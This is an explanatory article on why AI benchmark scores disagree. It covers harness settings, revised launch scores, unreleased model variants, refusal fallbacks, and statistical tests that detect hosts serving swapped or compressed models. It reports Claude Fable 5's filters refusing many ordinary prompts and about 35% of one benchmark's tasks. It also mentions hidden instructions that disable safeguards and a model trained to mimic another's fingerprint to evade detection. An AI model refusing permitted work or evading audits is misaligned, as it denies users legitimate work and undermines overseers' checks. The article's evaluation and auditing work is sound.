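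OpenAI had argued for these memory features before Astra came out. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled the company because Sol could beat commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, which deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its earlier moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

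OpenAI then ran Sol on the public games with its reasoning retained and compaction switched on. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. (The 7.8% is lower than 13.3% because official scores come from a different, semi-private set of games.)

### Why 99.9% against 7.8% was a false comparison

On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI listed 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol in the same row. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own API harness with two changed settings. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the row compares two harnesses as well as two models. The technology site TNW was among the outlets that repeated both scores without this caveat, as it admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

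In the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%, a gap of 55 points instead of the 92 in OpenAI's row. When both models get the memory features, Astra scores 99.9% and Sol scores 38.3%, a gap of about 60 points, though on different games. Astra is clearly much better than Sol at this test, but OpenAI's row exaggerated the difference.

The row also listed an official score of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the foundation had time to test the model on ARC-AGI-3 at only one effort level, "high". Readers were therefore comparing the best of six runs in a favourable harness with a single run in a minimal one. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia, so 30.2% is a poor guide to what the model can do in a better harness.

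### The scores that OpenAI changed after publication

OpenAI published its launch page shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon with several different scores. It would not disclose why it had withdrawn the page, but said the reason had nothing to do with the scores. Forlini, a reporter at Fortune, compared archived copies:

| Score | First version (%) | Later that day (%) | 4 September (%) |
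|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Sol, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8 | 78 | 83 |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83 | 80.5 | 83 |

Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems, stayed at 97.6% throughout, so the temporary changes made its lead look larger. By 5 September, the page again listed Fable 5.1 at 87.8%.

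OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. The company said it had made the changes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, suspect "benchmaxxing", re-running a test under different conditions to get the highest score. They also complain that Astra's system card gives hardly any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of items. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes. He says the checkpoint, harness, computing budget and grading usually still change in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to state what changed whenever they revise a score.

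Some of the changes favoured Astra and others didn't, so their direction doesn't settle the question. Halving Astra's hallucination rate and lowering Fable 5.1's maths score both made Astra look better, but OpenAI reversed both changes. OpenAI also raised the HealthBench Professional scores of two Anthropic models, Fable 5.1 from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. The temporary doubling of Sol's exploit score made Astra's progress look smaller.

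Chance may explain some of the revisions. The FrontierMath scores of 97.6%, 87.8% and 78% match 40, 36 and 32 correct answers out of 41. If the test did have 41 problems, Fable 5.1's score fell by only four problems. The change in the hallucination rate is harder to judge because the number of test items is missing. With 100 items, a rate of 4.2% has a standard error of 2 points, so chance could easily explain a fall to 2%. With 5,000 items, the standard error would be 0.3 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation and OpenAI would need to provide another.

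Another change fits the critics' description better. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result for the Provider Adapter at "max" effort. The published page gives 99.9%, which matches the result at "high" effort. OpenAI seems to have replaced one real result with a better one. Its rule of reporting the highest score from any effort level allows this, and the difference is small, but the rule always pushes scores upwards.

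### One neutral setup, or each model at its best?

ARC Prize built its Standard harness to measure the model's own intelligence, not the skill of the people who write the software around it. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University that supports this approach. With a handmade harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's builders knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score came from the builders' knowledge of the game. Epoch AI similarly worries that tailoring a harness to each model encourages people to keep adjusting it until the score goes up, and makes models hard to compare.

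OpenAI argues that a harness can treat all models identically and still put some at a disadvantage. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and its products preserve that reasoning, so a harness that deletes it tests the model under a condition few customers will encounter. There was also a dispute about whether the harness was neutral. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, it centered on whether ARC Prize had called Sol through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

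François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that every API customer can use. He sees "a potential parity issue" if settings differ between companies, but finds this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

This seems the right place to draw the line, and it largely answers the objection from the Duke test. A handmade strategy failed on an unfamiliar game, whereas the Provider Adapter scored 99.9% on games that are not public. However, OpenAI found the two settings by investigating a low score on this same benchmark. Developers have much more reason to look for faults in a harness when their model does badly than when it does well, so such corrections will tend to raise scores even if each one is justified.

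A neutral setup shows how models compare when everything around them is equal. This is useful to a company choosing a model for its own software, although the company's harness may suit one model better than the neutral setup did. Testing each model at its best shows how much it can do with good support. This is the better guide for someone buying a finished product such as Claude Code or Codex, and for anyone judging danger, since a capable attacker won't limit a model to a minimal harness.

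Neither score can replace the other, so some testers now publish both. ARC Prize's testing policy now covers both harnesses and promises to report their results separately, with labels. Similarly, METR reported three estimates for Sol, and OpenAI reported one-attempt and four-attempt scores on SRE-Bench. Doing this thoroughly is expensive. The twelve Astra results cost about $358,500 in total, which few independent testers could afford to spend on one model and one benchmark.

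Labels can also get lost when someone condenses results into a single list. ARC Prize's *Results* page gives each model one ARC-AGI-3 score without naming the harness. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which is the Provider Adapter result, and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%.

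## Was the model that scored the model that was released?

Two scores can also disagree because they belong to different models with the same name. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on the public leaderboard LMArena, enough for second place. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta's announcement, which Willison quotes, attributed the 1417 to "an experimental chat version", but Meta had not released that version.

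### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

On LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena converts the votes into scores. If models A and B have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that a visitor prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of 100 points means 64%.

After questions from users, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's match-ups. The model's answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons, as The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In LMArena's ranking that adjusts for length and formatting, the experimental version dropped only to fifth, so visitors probably liked something else about it too, such as its tone.

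Meta had not clearly broken a rule. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not forbid customised versions and that Meta had correctly labelled this one "Experimental". But readers were not told that the result did not apply to the downloadable model. LMArena complained in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it tightened its policy.

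Meta's denials mostly concerned issues other than whether it had released the model that was scored. According to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, an anonymous post alleged that managers had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the last stage of training. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, called the claim that Meta had trained on test sets "simply not true". He also said the uneven quality users were seeing came from services that had not yet set up the models properly, rather than from the models themselves.

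Some problems with early test results weren't Meta's fault. When Artificial Analysis began accepting answers in a format it had previously marked wrong, its index score for Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43, while Maverick's rose by only one point. This doesn't explain the LMArena result, which Al-Dahle didn't dispute in either of his denials. Forlini later wrote that Meta had denied publishing scores from an internal version, but an earlier article in Fortune (2026) reports that Meta admitted using specialised, unreleased versions. The announcement supports Fortune's account, at least for LMArena.

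Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in January 2026, telling the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". In *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, the interviewer, Heikkilä, paraphrases him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun did not lead the team, and he has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

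His account still matters because of his seniority, but outsiders have documented the use of a special version only on LMArena. Epoch AI's re-run of the released Maverick on GPQA Diamond gave no sign that the reported score came from a different version.

### Why the best of ten checkpoints scores too high

A developer can inflate its published score by testing several checkpoints and publishing the best result, even without building a special version. Publishing the best result from several effort levels inflates the score in the same way.

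Suppose that ten checkpoints are equally good, with a true score of 80%, and that run noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The developer runs each checkpoint once. The probability that all ten scores stay below some level is the tenth power of the probability that one score does. For the highest score to have an even chance of staying below a level, each single score must therefore have a 93.3% chance of doing so, since 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. On a normal distribution, that level is 1.5 standard deviations above the true score. The average of the highest score is slightly greater, at 1.54 standard deviations:

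$$E[\text{highest score}] = 80 + 1.54 \times 2 \approx 83.1$$

The developer publishes 83.1%, and an outsider who re-runs the same checkpoint with the same settings gets 80% on average. The score came from a real run of the right model, but it is about three points too high. The developer can remove the bias by running the chosen checkpoint again and publishing only the new result. It can also reduce the bias by averaging several runs of each checkpoint before choosing one. With 16 runs each, the noise falls to 0.5 points and the bias to 0.8.

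In practice, some checkpoints are better than others, so choosing the one with the highest score also tends to pick a better model. That part of the gain remains when the test is re-run, provided the developer releases the checkpoint it chose.

Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark is worse. With five benchmarks and the same ten checkpoints, every score in the table is about three points too high. The chance that one checkpoint scored best on all five is 1 in 10,000, so the scores almost certainly don't all come from one model. If the developer instead picks the checkpoint with the best average across the five, the noise in that average is 2/√5, or 0.9 points, and each score is only about 1.4 points too high.

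When a table shows the best score from any checkpoint in each row, real differences between the checkpoints can inflate it much more than luck does. One checkpoint might score 80% on coding and 70% on writing, and another 70% on coding and 80% on writing. The table would show 80% for both, which neither checkpoint can do. If Heikkilä's paraphrase of LeCun is accurate, Meta's table for Llama 4 had this fault.

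### Private variants on LMArena

LMArena lets developers test unreleased models under false names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled match-ups from January to March 2025 and identified ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, with all of Meta's tested shortly before the Llama 4 launch. Meta's total was 43 including a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. A developer could see all the scores and keep only the best variant.

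The researchers and LMArena disagree about how much this helps. A simulation by Singh and colleagues produced large gains, although their summary and main text give different figures. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points with 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The method from the ten-checkpoint example shows why the figures are so far apart. The best of 20 equal candidates is on average 1.87 standard deviations too high, and the best of 50 is 2.25. Dividing each claimed gain by the right multiple gives the spread between variants that it implies:

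| Estimate | Variants | Gain for the best (points) | Implied standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | about 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | about 50 | 27 |
| LMArena | 50 | about 11 | 5 |

So the dispute is mostly about how much the variants differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical objection, argues that the researchers chose how much the variants in their simulation differ, and that this choice determines the result. LMArena's own figure covers identical variants, whose scores differ only through luck in the voting. LMArena argues that this luck fades as new votes come in, and that finding a truly better variant is what a benchmark is for.

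Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so LMArena is right that the gap could easily be chance, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, a gap of a little more than two standard errors, with nine models between them.

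LMArena's defence holds only if the developer releases the variant it picked. Meta didn't release the Maverick variant it picked, so users got none of the benefit of the selection. LMArena had also said that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. Willison was disappointed by this reply because it ignored the main complaint, that companies can enter dozens of models and hide all but the best result.

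Both sides have something at stake. Many of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that LMArena was showing their model to fewer visitors than its commercial rivals. They say that only a few favoured companies knew about private testing, and they found no academic lab using it. LMArena replies that its policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to everyone, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025. (Singh and colleagues count four of Cohere's on the main leaderboard, all part of their experiment.)

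"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that LMArena permanently publish every variant's score and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. LMArena offered a smaller change. If a developer has tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena will mark the released model's score "provisional" until it has received 2,000 new votes after release. The new votes help correct a score that was high by luck, but the rule would not stop a developer from releasing a different version from the one tested.

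### OpenAI's o3: an earlier and costlier version

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. At the announcement, its research chief Mark Chen claimed a score of over 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark Epoch AI had made for OpenAI, which had access to most of the problems. No other model had exceeded 2%. Chen mentioned "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computation on each answer. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it, BusinessGhana reported.

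The 15-point gap is about four standard errors, so chance doesn't explain it, but several things changed at once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a better harness, more computation or a different set of problems (180 in one edition, 290 in the next). Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use, which could cause such differences. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, though the 25% score drew more attention.

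Epoch found a similar gap for o3-mini, a smaller model. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* gives OpenAI's figure as over 32% and Epoch's as 11%. Epoch again suspected that differences in the harness, the amount of computation or the problem set explained the gap, but acknowledged that it did not fully know OpenAI's methods. All these scores are imprecise measures of mathematical ability, because Epoch has since corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems.

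The ARC Prize Foundation's results make a better comparison, since one tester ran both versions of o3 on the same semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The scores for the released version come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025):

| Version | Setting | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | low compute | 76 |
| Preview, December 2024 | high compute (172 times as much) | 88 |
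| Released, April 2025 | low | 41 |
| Released, April 2025 | medium | 53 |
| Released, April 2025 | high | no valid score |

Every setting of the released o3 uses less computation than the preview did, so "low" means different things in the two versions. At the medium setting, the released model answered 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have scored only 60%.

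On its high setting, the released model answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize warned against reporting 82% as a score, because the model returned answers to the easier puzzles first. Its score on the full set would have been between about 30%, if it had failed every puzzle it didn't answer, and about 93%, if it had solved them all.

Less computation was only one reason for the drop. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that the preview had trained on much of the public ARC-AGI-1 material. The comparison therefore shows how misleading the December score was as a guide to the April product, but not how much each change contributed to the drop.

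OpenAI gave both versions the same name, which was a problem because it encouraged customers to expect 88% from a model that scored 53%. ARC Prize addressed this by calling the older version "o3-preview" and adding a note to its December post on the day OpenAI released o3. Still, OpenAI had good reasons to make the released model faster and cheaper, and a company may reasonably show what a research version can do.

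The scored model can still differ from the released one. OpenAI says the scores on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra may differ slightly from the model's performance in ChatGPT, according to Forlini. Such a difference can come from testing at a reasoning level that customers can't buy, as with Sol's exploit score.

### Claude Fable 5: one name, two models

Like Fable 5.2, Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) had filters that blocked some prompts. Its filters covered some prompts on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. Anthropic's apps passed blocked prompts to Opus 4.8, but API users got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback. Testers could therefore get different scores from the same model on the same questions.

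Vals AI, which tests models on practical tasks, published two sets of scores, described in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. One includes the answers from Opus 4.8, and the other counts every refusal as a failure:

| Test | With fallback (%) | Refusals as failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18 | 55.56 |
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14 | 74.92 |

The choice moves Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond. It hardly affects the overall index, because most of the other tasks rarely triggered the filters.

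If both GPQA scores come from the same runs, Opus 4.8 answered between about 38% and 44% of the questions. The fallback to Opus added 37.6 points, so Opus must have answered at least that share of the questions, and Fable must have answered at least the 55.6% that it got right. Fable's accuracy on the questions it answered itself was therefore between 89% and 100%.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks with checkable results, separates the two models in another way. Its testers reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, often handing over to Opus 4.8 partway through. They calculated pass rates for the tasks that Fable completed alone as well as for all tasks:

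| Tasks | Fable 5 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | Opus 4.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 worked alone | 22.8 | 23.8 | 15.8 |
| Opus 4.8 took over | 17.6 | – | – |
| All tasks | 22.0 | 24.0 | – |

On the tasks it did alone, Fable 5 was almost level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and well ahead of Opus 4.8. The figures are slightly inconsistent, though. If Opus took over in 35% of the tasks, the weighted average would be 21.0%, not 22.0%. Handovers may have been rarer in the tasks that counted towards the score, or the testers may have weighted the tasks differently.

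Including the fallback answers is fair if the goal is to measure what a customer gets from Anthropic's apps, or from the API with the fallback switched on. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 this way, with Opus answering about 8% of its tasks. However, this method counts another model's answers as Fable's. According to the same article, the fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%, so a score there would be little evidence of Fable's ability.

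Counting refusals as failures is useful to a company that plans to use the API without a fallback. A biology company, for example, needs to know that the model will refuse many of its questions. But 94th place on GPQA Diamond is a poor measure of Fable's scientific knowledge, since most of the lost points come from refusals.

Leaving out the blocked tasks comes closest to measuring the model itself, but the remaining tasks are not a random sample, because the filters mainly remove tasks in certain sciences and cybersecurity. A fair comparison must use the same reduced set for every model, as Agents' Last Exam did. The tester also has to search the logs, because Claude Code recorded a switch there instead of in the answer.

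The fallback score seems the best headline figure for a product, as long as the tester publishes the share of tasks that another model answered. The refusal score should stand next to it for API customers. Both need a date, because Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time and so change the scores without changing the model. (Some scores are missing altogether: ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because of Anthropic's rules on keeping data.)

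### What a report must state about the version

For an outsider to check which version earned a score, a launch report needs to include the following:

- **The exact version.** "Maverick" and "o3" each referred to two different models. An API identifier that never changes its meaning would distinguish them. For open-weight models, the developer can publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, which lets anyone confirm that they have downloaded the tested weights.
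- **Whether customers can use it.** If the developer tested a preview, or used more computation than it sells, it should say so next to the score and re-test the released version at a setting that customers can buy.
- **How the developer chose it.** The report should give the number of checkpoints tested, the benchmarks used to choose between them, and whether the published score comes from a new run after the choice. It should also confirm that one checkpoint produced the whole table, or mark the rows where another one did.
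- **What else answered.** The report should state which safeguards were on, how many tasks the model refused or passed to another model, and how the tester scored those tasks.

Most of this takes the developer almost no extra work, because it has to keep track of its checkpoints and settings anyway. Doing a new run after choosing a checkpoint takes more work, but only the chosen checkpoint needs one.

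## How can an outsider tell which model is being served?

Even if a launch report names the exact checkpoint, a customer may be using something else. Many companies host open-weight models and sell access to them, and resellers offer closed models at a discount. A host can compress a model to save money, add hidden instructions to the customer's prompt, or answer with a different model. The customer sees only text under the name of the model they asked for, and that model's published score doesn't measure a product that runs something else.

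A model's score can depend heavily on which provider hosts it. Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on GPQA Diamond through 15 providers. The model scored around 80% on Together and Fireworks but below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud, The Decoder reported. Epoch AI considers the provider the biggest source of variation in scores, especially for open models.

### Faulty serving or a different model?

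Failed requests can lower a host's score, so a low score does not show that the host swapped the model. Epoch counted a request as a wrong answer if it kept failing after several tries. A model that would otherwise score 80% scores 40% if half of its requests fail. Mancer and AtlasCloud returned some empty or cut-off answers, and Mancer also rejected requests for exceeding its rate limit, so errors alone could explain the worst results. Fireworks did well when Epoch called it directly but returned errors and cut-off answers through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts.

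Settings can also fail to reach the provider. OpenRouter didn't pass the reasoning effort setting for OpenAI's gpt-oss to Amazon Bedrock, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch found that providers serve new models worse than established ones, which is unfortunate because demand for independent scores is highest just after a launch. MiniMax similarly reported a 23-point gap on tau-bench between two interfaces to the same model.

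There is better evidence of substitution among resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", which sell unofficial access to closed models in places where the developers don't offer it. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The team tested eight models on each of three of the services using LLMmap, a program that sends a model a set of prompts and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the model the reseller claimed to offer. Two resellers sold a model as GPT-5 that most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

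At least two of the 11 mismatches are probably not fraud, because the closest match was a larger and more expensive model from the same family, such as GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini, which a dishonest reseller would have no reason to serve. When the researchers tested LLMmap on six endpoints (API addresses) they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. But six endpoints is a small sample, and the researchers say that a match supports a claim of substitution without proving it.

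Their results also show that performance and identity can come apart. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on MedQA, a medical exam, through Google's API and about 37% through all three resellers. Yet LLMmap identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash every time, so the cause may be faulty serving. Conversely, one reseller's GPT-4o mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B. The real GPT-4o mini scores 44.6% on GPQA Diamond and Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.9%, so a re-run of that benchmark would have missed the swap. (A harder maths test, AIME 2025, separates them more clearly, at 14.4% and 3.3%.)

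### Comparing two sets of answers

Statistical identity tests compare the served model's answers with those of a reference, which is a copy or an API that the tester trusts. Suppose a tester asks both of them the same question 200 times. The reference gives answer A in 80% of cases and the served model in 65%. If they were the same model, the best estimate of its true rate would be the average, 72.5%. The difference divided by its standard error is

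$$z=\frac{0.80-0.65}{\sqrt{0.725\times 0.275\times\left(\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{200}\right)}}=\frac{0.15}{0.0447}\approx 3.4$$

A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries, so the two almost certainly behave differently. It doesn't matter whether A is the right answer. Questions without a right answer work well, because a model asked to pick a random number tends to pick certain numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models.

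Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five such questions and ask each one 50 times. As the questions have more than two possible answers, they replace *z* with the chi-squared statistic:

$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(\text{observed count}-\text{expected count})^2}{\text{expected count}}$$

The sum covers every answer from both sources, and the expected counts assume that both sources give each answer at the same rate. With only two possible answers, χ² equals *z*², which is 11.3 in the example.

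Each question produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the models are the same. To combine the five p-values, the researchers calculate

$$T=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\arctan T}{\pi}$$

This formula gives the most weight to the question that shows the clearest difference. If four questions have a p-value of 0.5 and the fifth has a p-value of 0.001, *T* is 63.7 and the combined p-value is 0.005, which is strong evidence of a difference. The plain average of the five p-values is 0.4, so a tester who relied on it would miss the difference.

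Miao and colleagues tested all 240 pairs in which one of 16 models is served under another's name. With 250 requests, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time for the four claimed models they examined most closely. Such a check costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The tester also needs 5,000 reference answers, which cost at most $0.96 for these models and can be reused in later checks. But every pair involved two different models, so the results don't show whether the test would detect a compressed copy of the claimed model.

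### Compressed copies are harder to catch

Hosts compress models by quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16. This makes the model cheaper to run and changes its answers only slightly.

Simple checks fail to distinguish a model from a compressed copy of it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell the text of four models from that of their 8-bit copies, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. In earlier work, the same approach had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Asking the model for its name didn't help either, since models can rarely report how many bits their weights have, and a hidden instruction can make them give a false name. On the knowledge test MMLU, the compressed copies of five models scored within half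 a point of the originals.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare longer pieces of text. They send 25 prompts to the API and to a trusted copy, about ten times each, and limit the answers to 50 tokens. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

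$$\text{MMD}=S_{\text{ref,ref}}+S_{\text{api,api}}-2\,S_{\text{ref,api}}$$

Each *S* is the average similarity between answers from the same source or from different sources. Suppose two reference answers share 20 tokens on average, and so do two API answers, but a reference answer and an API answer share only 17. The MMD is then 20 + 20 − (2 × 17) = 6. To check whether chance could explain a value of 6, the tester can shuffle the answers randomly between the two groups and recalculate the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give an MMD of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

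With 250 answers from each source, this test caught a typical case of compression or watermarking 77.4% of the time. It did much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It almost always caught a complete swap, except between closely related Llama models, where it succeeded about three times in four. In summer 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 endpoints for four Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that Together did not see the results before publication.)

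Cai and colleagues got weaker results when they tried the same test on 8-bit copies. The test detected the compression in smaller models less than 20% of the time, so passing it is poor evidence that a host uses the full weights.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. The tester sends 100 prompts taken from real users' conversations and generates 100 answers to each on a trusted copy. The copy then scores every answer by how unexpected its tokens are. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of the 100 reference answers. Written as fractions from 0 to 1, the 100 rankings should therefore be spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they are from an even spread:

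$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u_i-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

Here *n* is the number of prompts, $u_i$ is the *i*-th smallest fraction, and (*i* − 0.5)/*n* is the value $u_i$ would have if the fractions were evenly spaced.

Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that send anywhere from none to all of their requests to a compressed copy of the model. The table gives the detection rate averaged over that range, for their test and for an MMD test with the same number of API answers. A useless test would score about 0.05, its false alarm rate.

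| Model | 4-bit copy, rank test | 4-bit copy, MMD | 8-bit copy, rank test | 8-bit copy, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

With 100 API answers, both tests have a fair chance of catching 4-bit copies but almost no chance of catching 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. The rank test is much better at detecting hidden instructions that switch off a model's safeguards, with averages from 0.86 to 0.90. It requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

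### Log probabilities

A model chooses each token from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones, which contain far more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token and repeat this ten times. They do the same on another occasion or with another host. The statistic is the average change in the candidates' log probabilities:

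$$S=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\right|$$

There are *k* candidate tokens, and $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two sets. Shuffling again shows whether *S* is larger than chance would produce.

The researchers tried this on five small models and 290 altered versions of them. They counted a test as reliable if an altered model got a higher statistic than an unaltered one at least 90% of the time. By that standard, their test could detect the removal of about one weight in 1,000, whereas the MMD test could detect removal only when half of the weights were gone. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost 14 cents with their test and $146 with the MMD test.

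Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They could not confirm the changes because two hosts refused to give details and two others did not reply.

The main drawback is limited access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned them, and in March 2025 Anthropic's API returned none, according to Cai and colleagues. The test can also miss a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

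### Hosts that swap the model only some of the time

A host can save money with less risk of being caught by sending only a share of its requests to a cheaper model. Suppose the substitute in the answer A example handles 20% of requests. The host then returns answer A in 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 65% = 77% of cases. The gap is three points instead of 15, and with 200 answers from each side *z* is only 0.7. To reach 3.4 again, the tester would need about 4,200 answers from each. Cai and colleagues found that the MMD test has the same weakness. When a compressed copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest host.

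It helps to look for answers that the claimed model hardly ever gives. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random numbers and strings and count the unusual responses. If the claimed model gives an unusual response at a rate α, the substitute at a rate *q* and the suspect API at a rate *f*, the substitute's share of the traffic is

$$\hat\varepsilon=\frac{f-\alpha}{q-\alpha}$$

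With rates of 2% for the advertised model, 60% for the substitute (*q*) and 14% for the service being tested, the substitute's share is 0.12/0.58, or about 21%. A system called IRIS detected a 30% share 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms. Those detection figures apply only to pairs of models that differ enough in their unusual responses. If the tester has not tested the substitute beforehand, *q* is unknown and the formula gives only a lower limit for the share.

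A determined host can hide a substitution better than by random mixing if it recognises test requests and sends them to the real model. The letter "x" sent every hour, or 50 requests for a random number, are easy to recognise as tests. Prompts from real conversations are harder to spot, which is the best argument for the rank test even though it requires the model's weights. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also cite GhostPrint, which showed that a developer can train a weak model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

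### Hashes, secure processors and proofs

Cryptographic methods are meant to prove which weights produced an answer instead of inferring it from the text. Most start with a hash of the weights file, a kind of checksum that changes if anyone alters the file. A developer can publish a hash even for a closed model, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. But a hash alone cannot show what is running behind an API.

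A secure processor can make that connection through a procedure called attestation:

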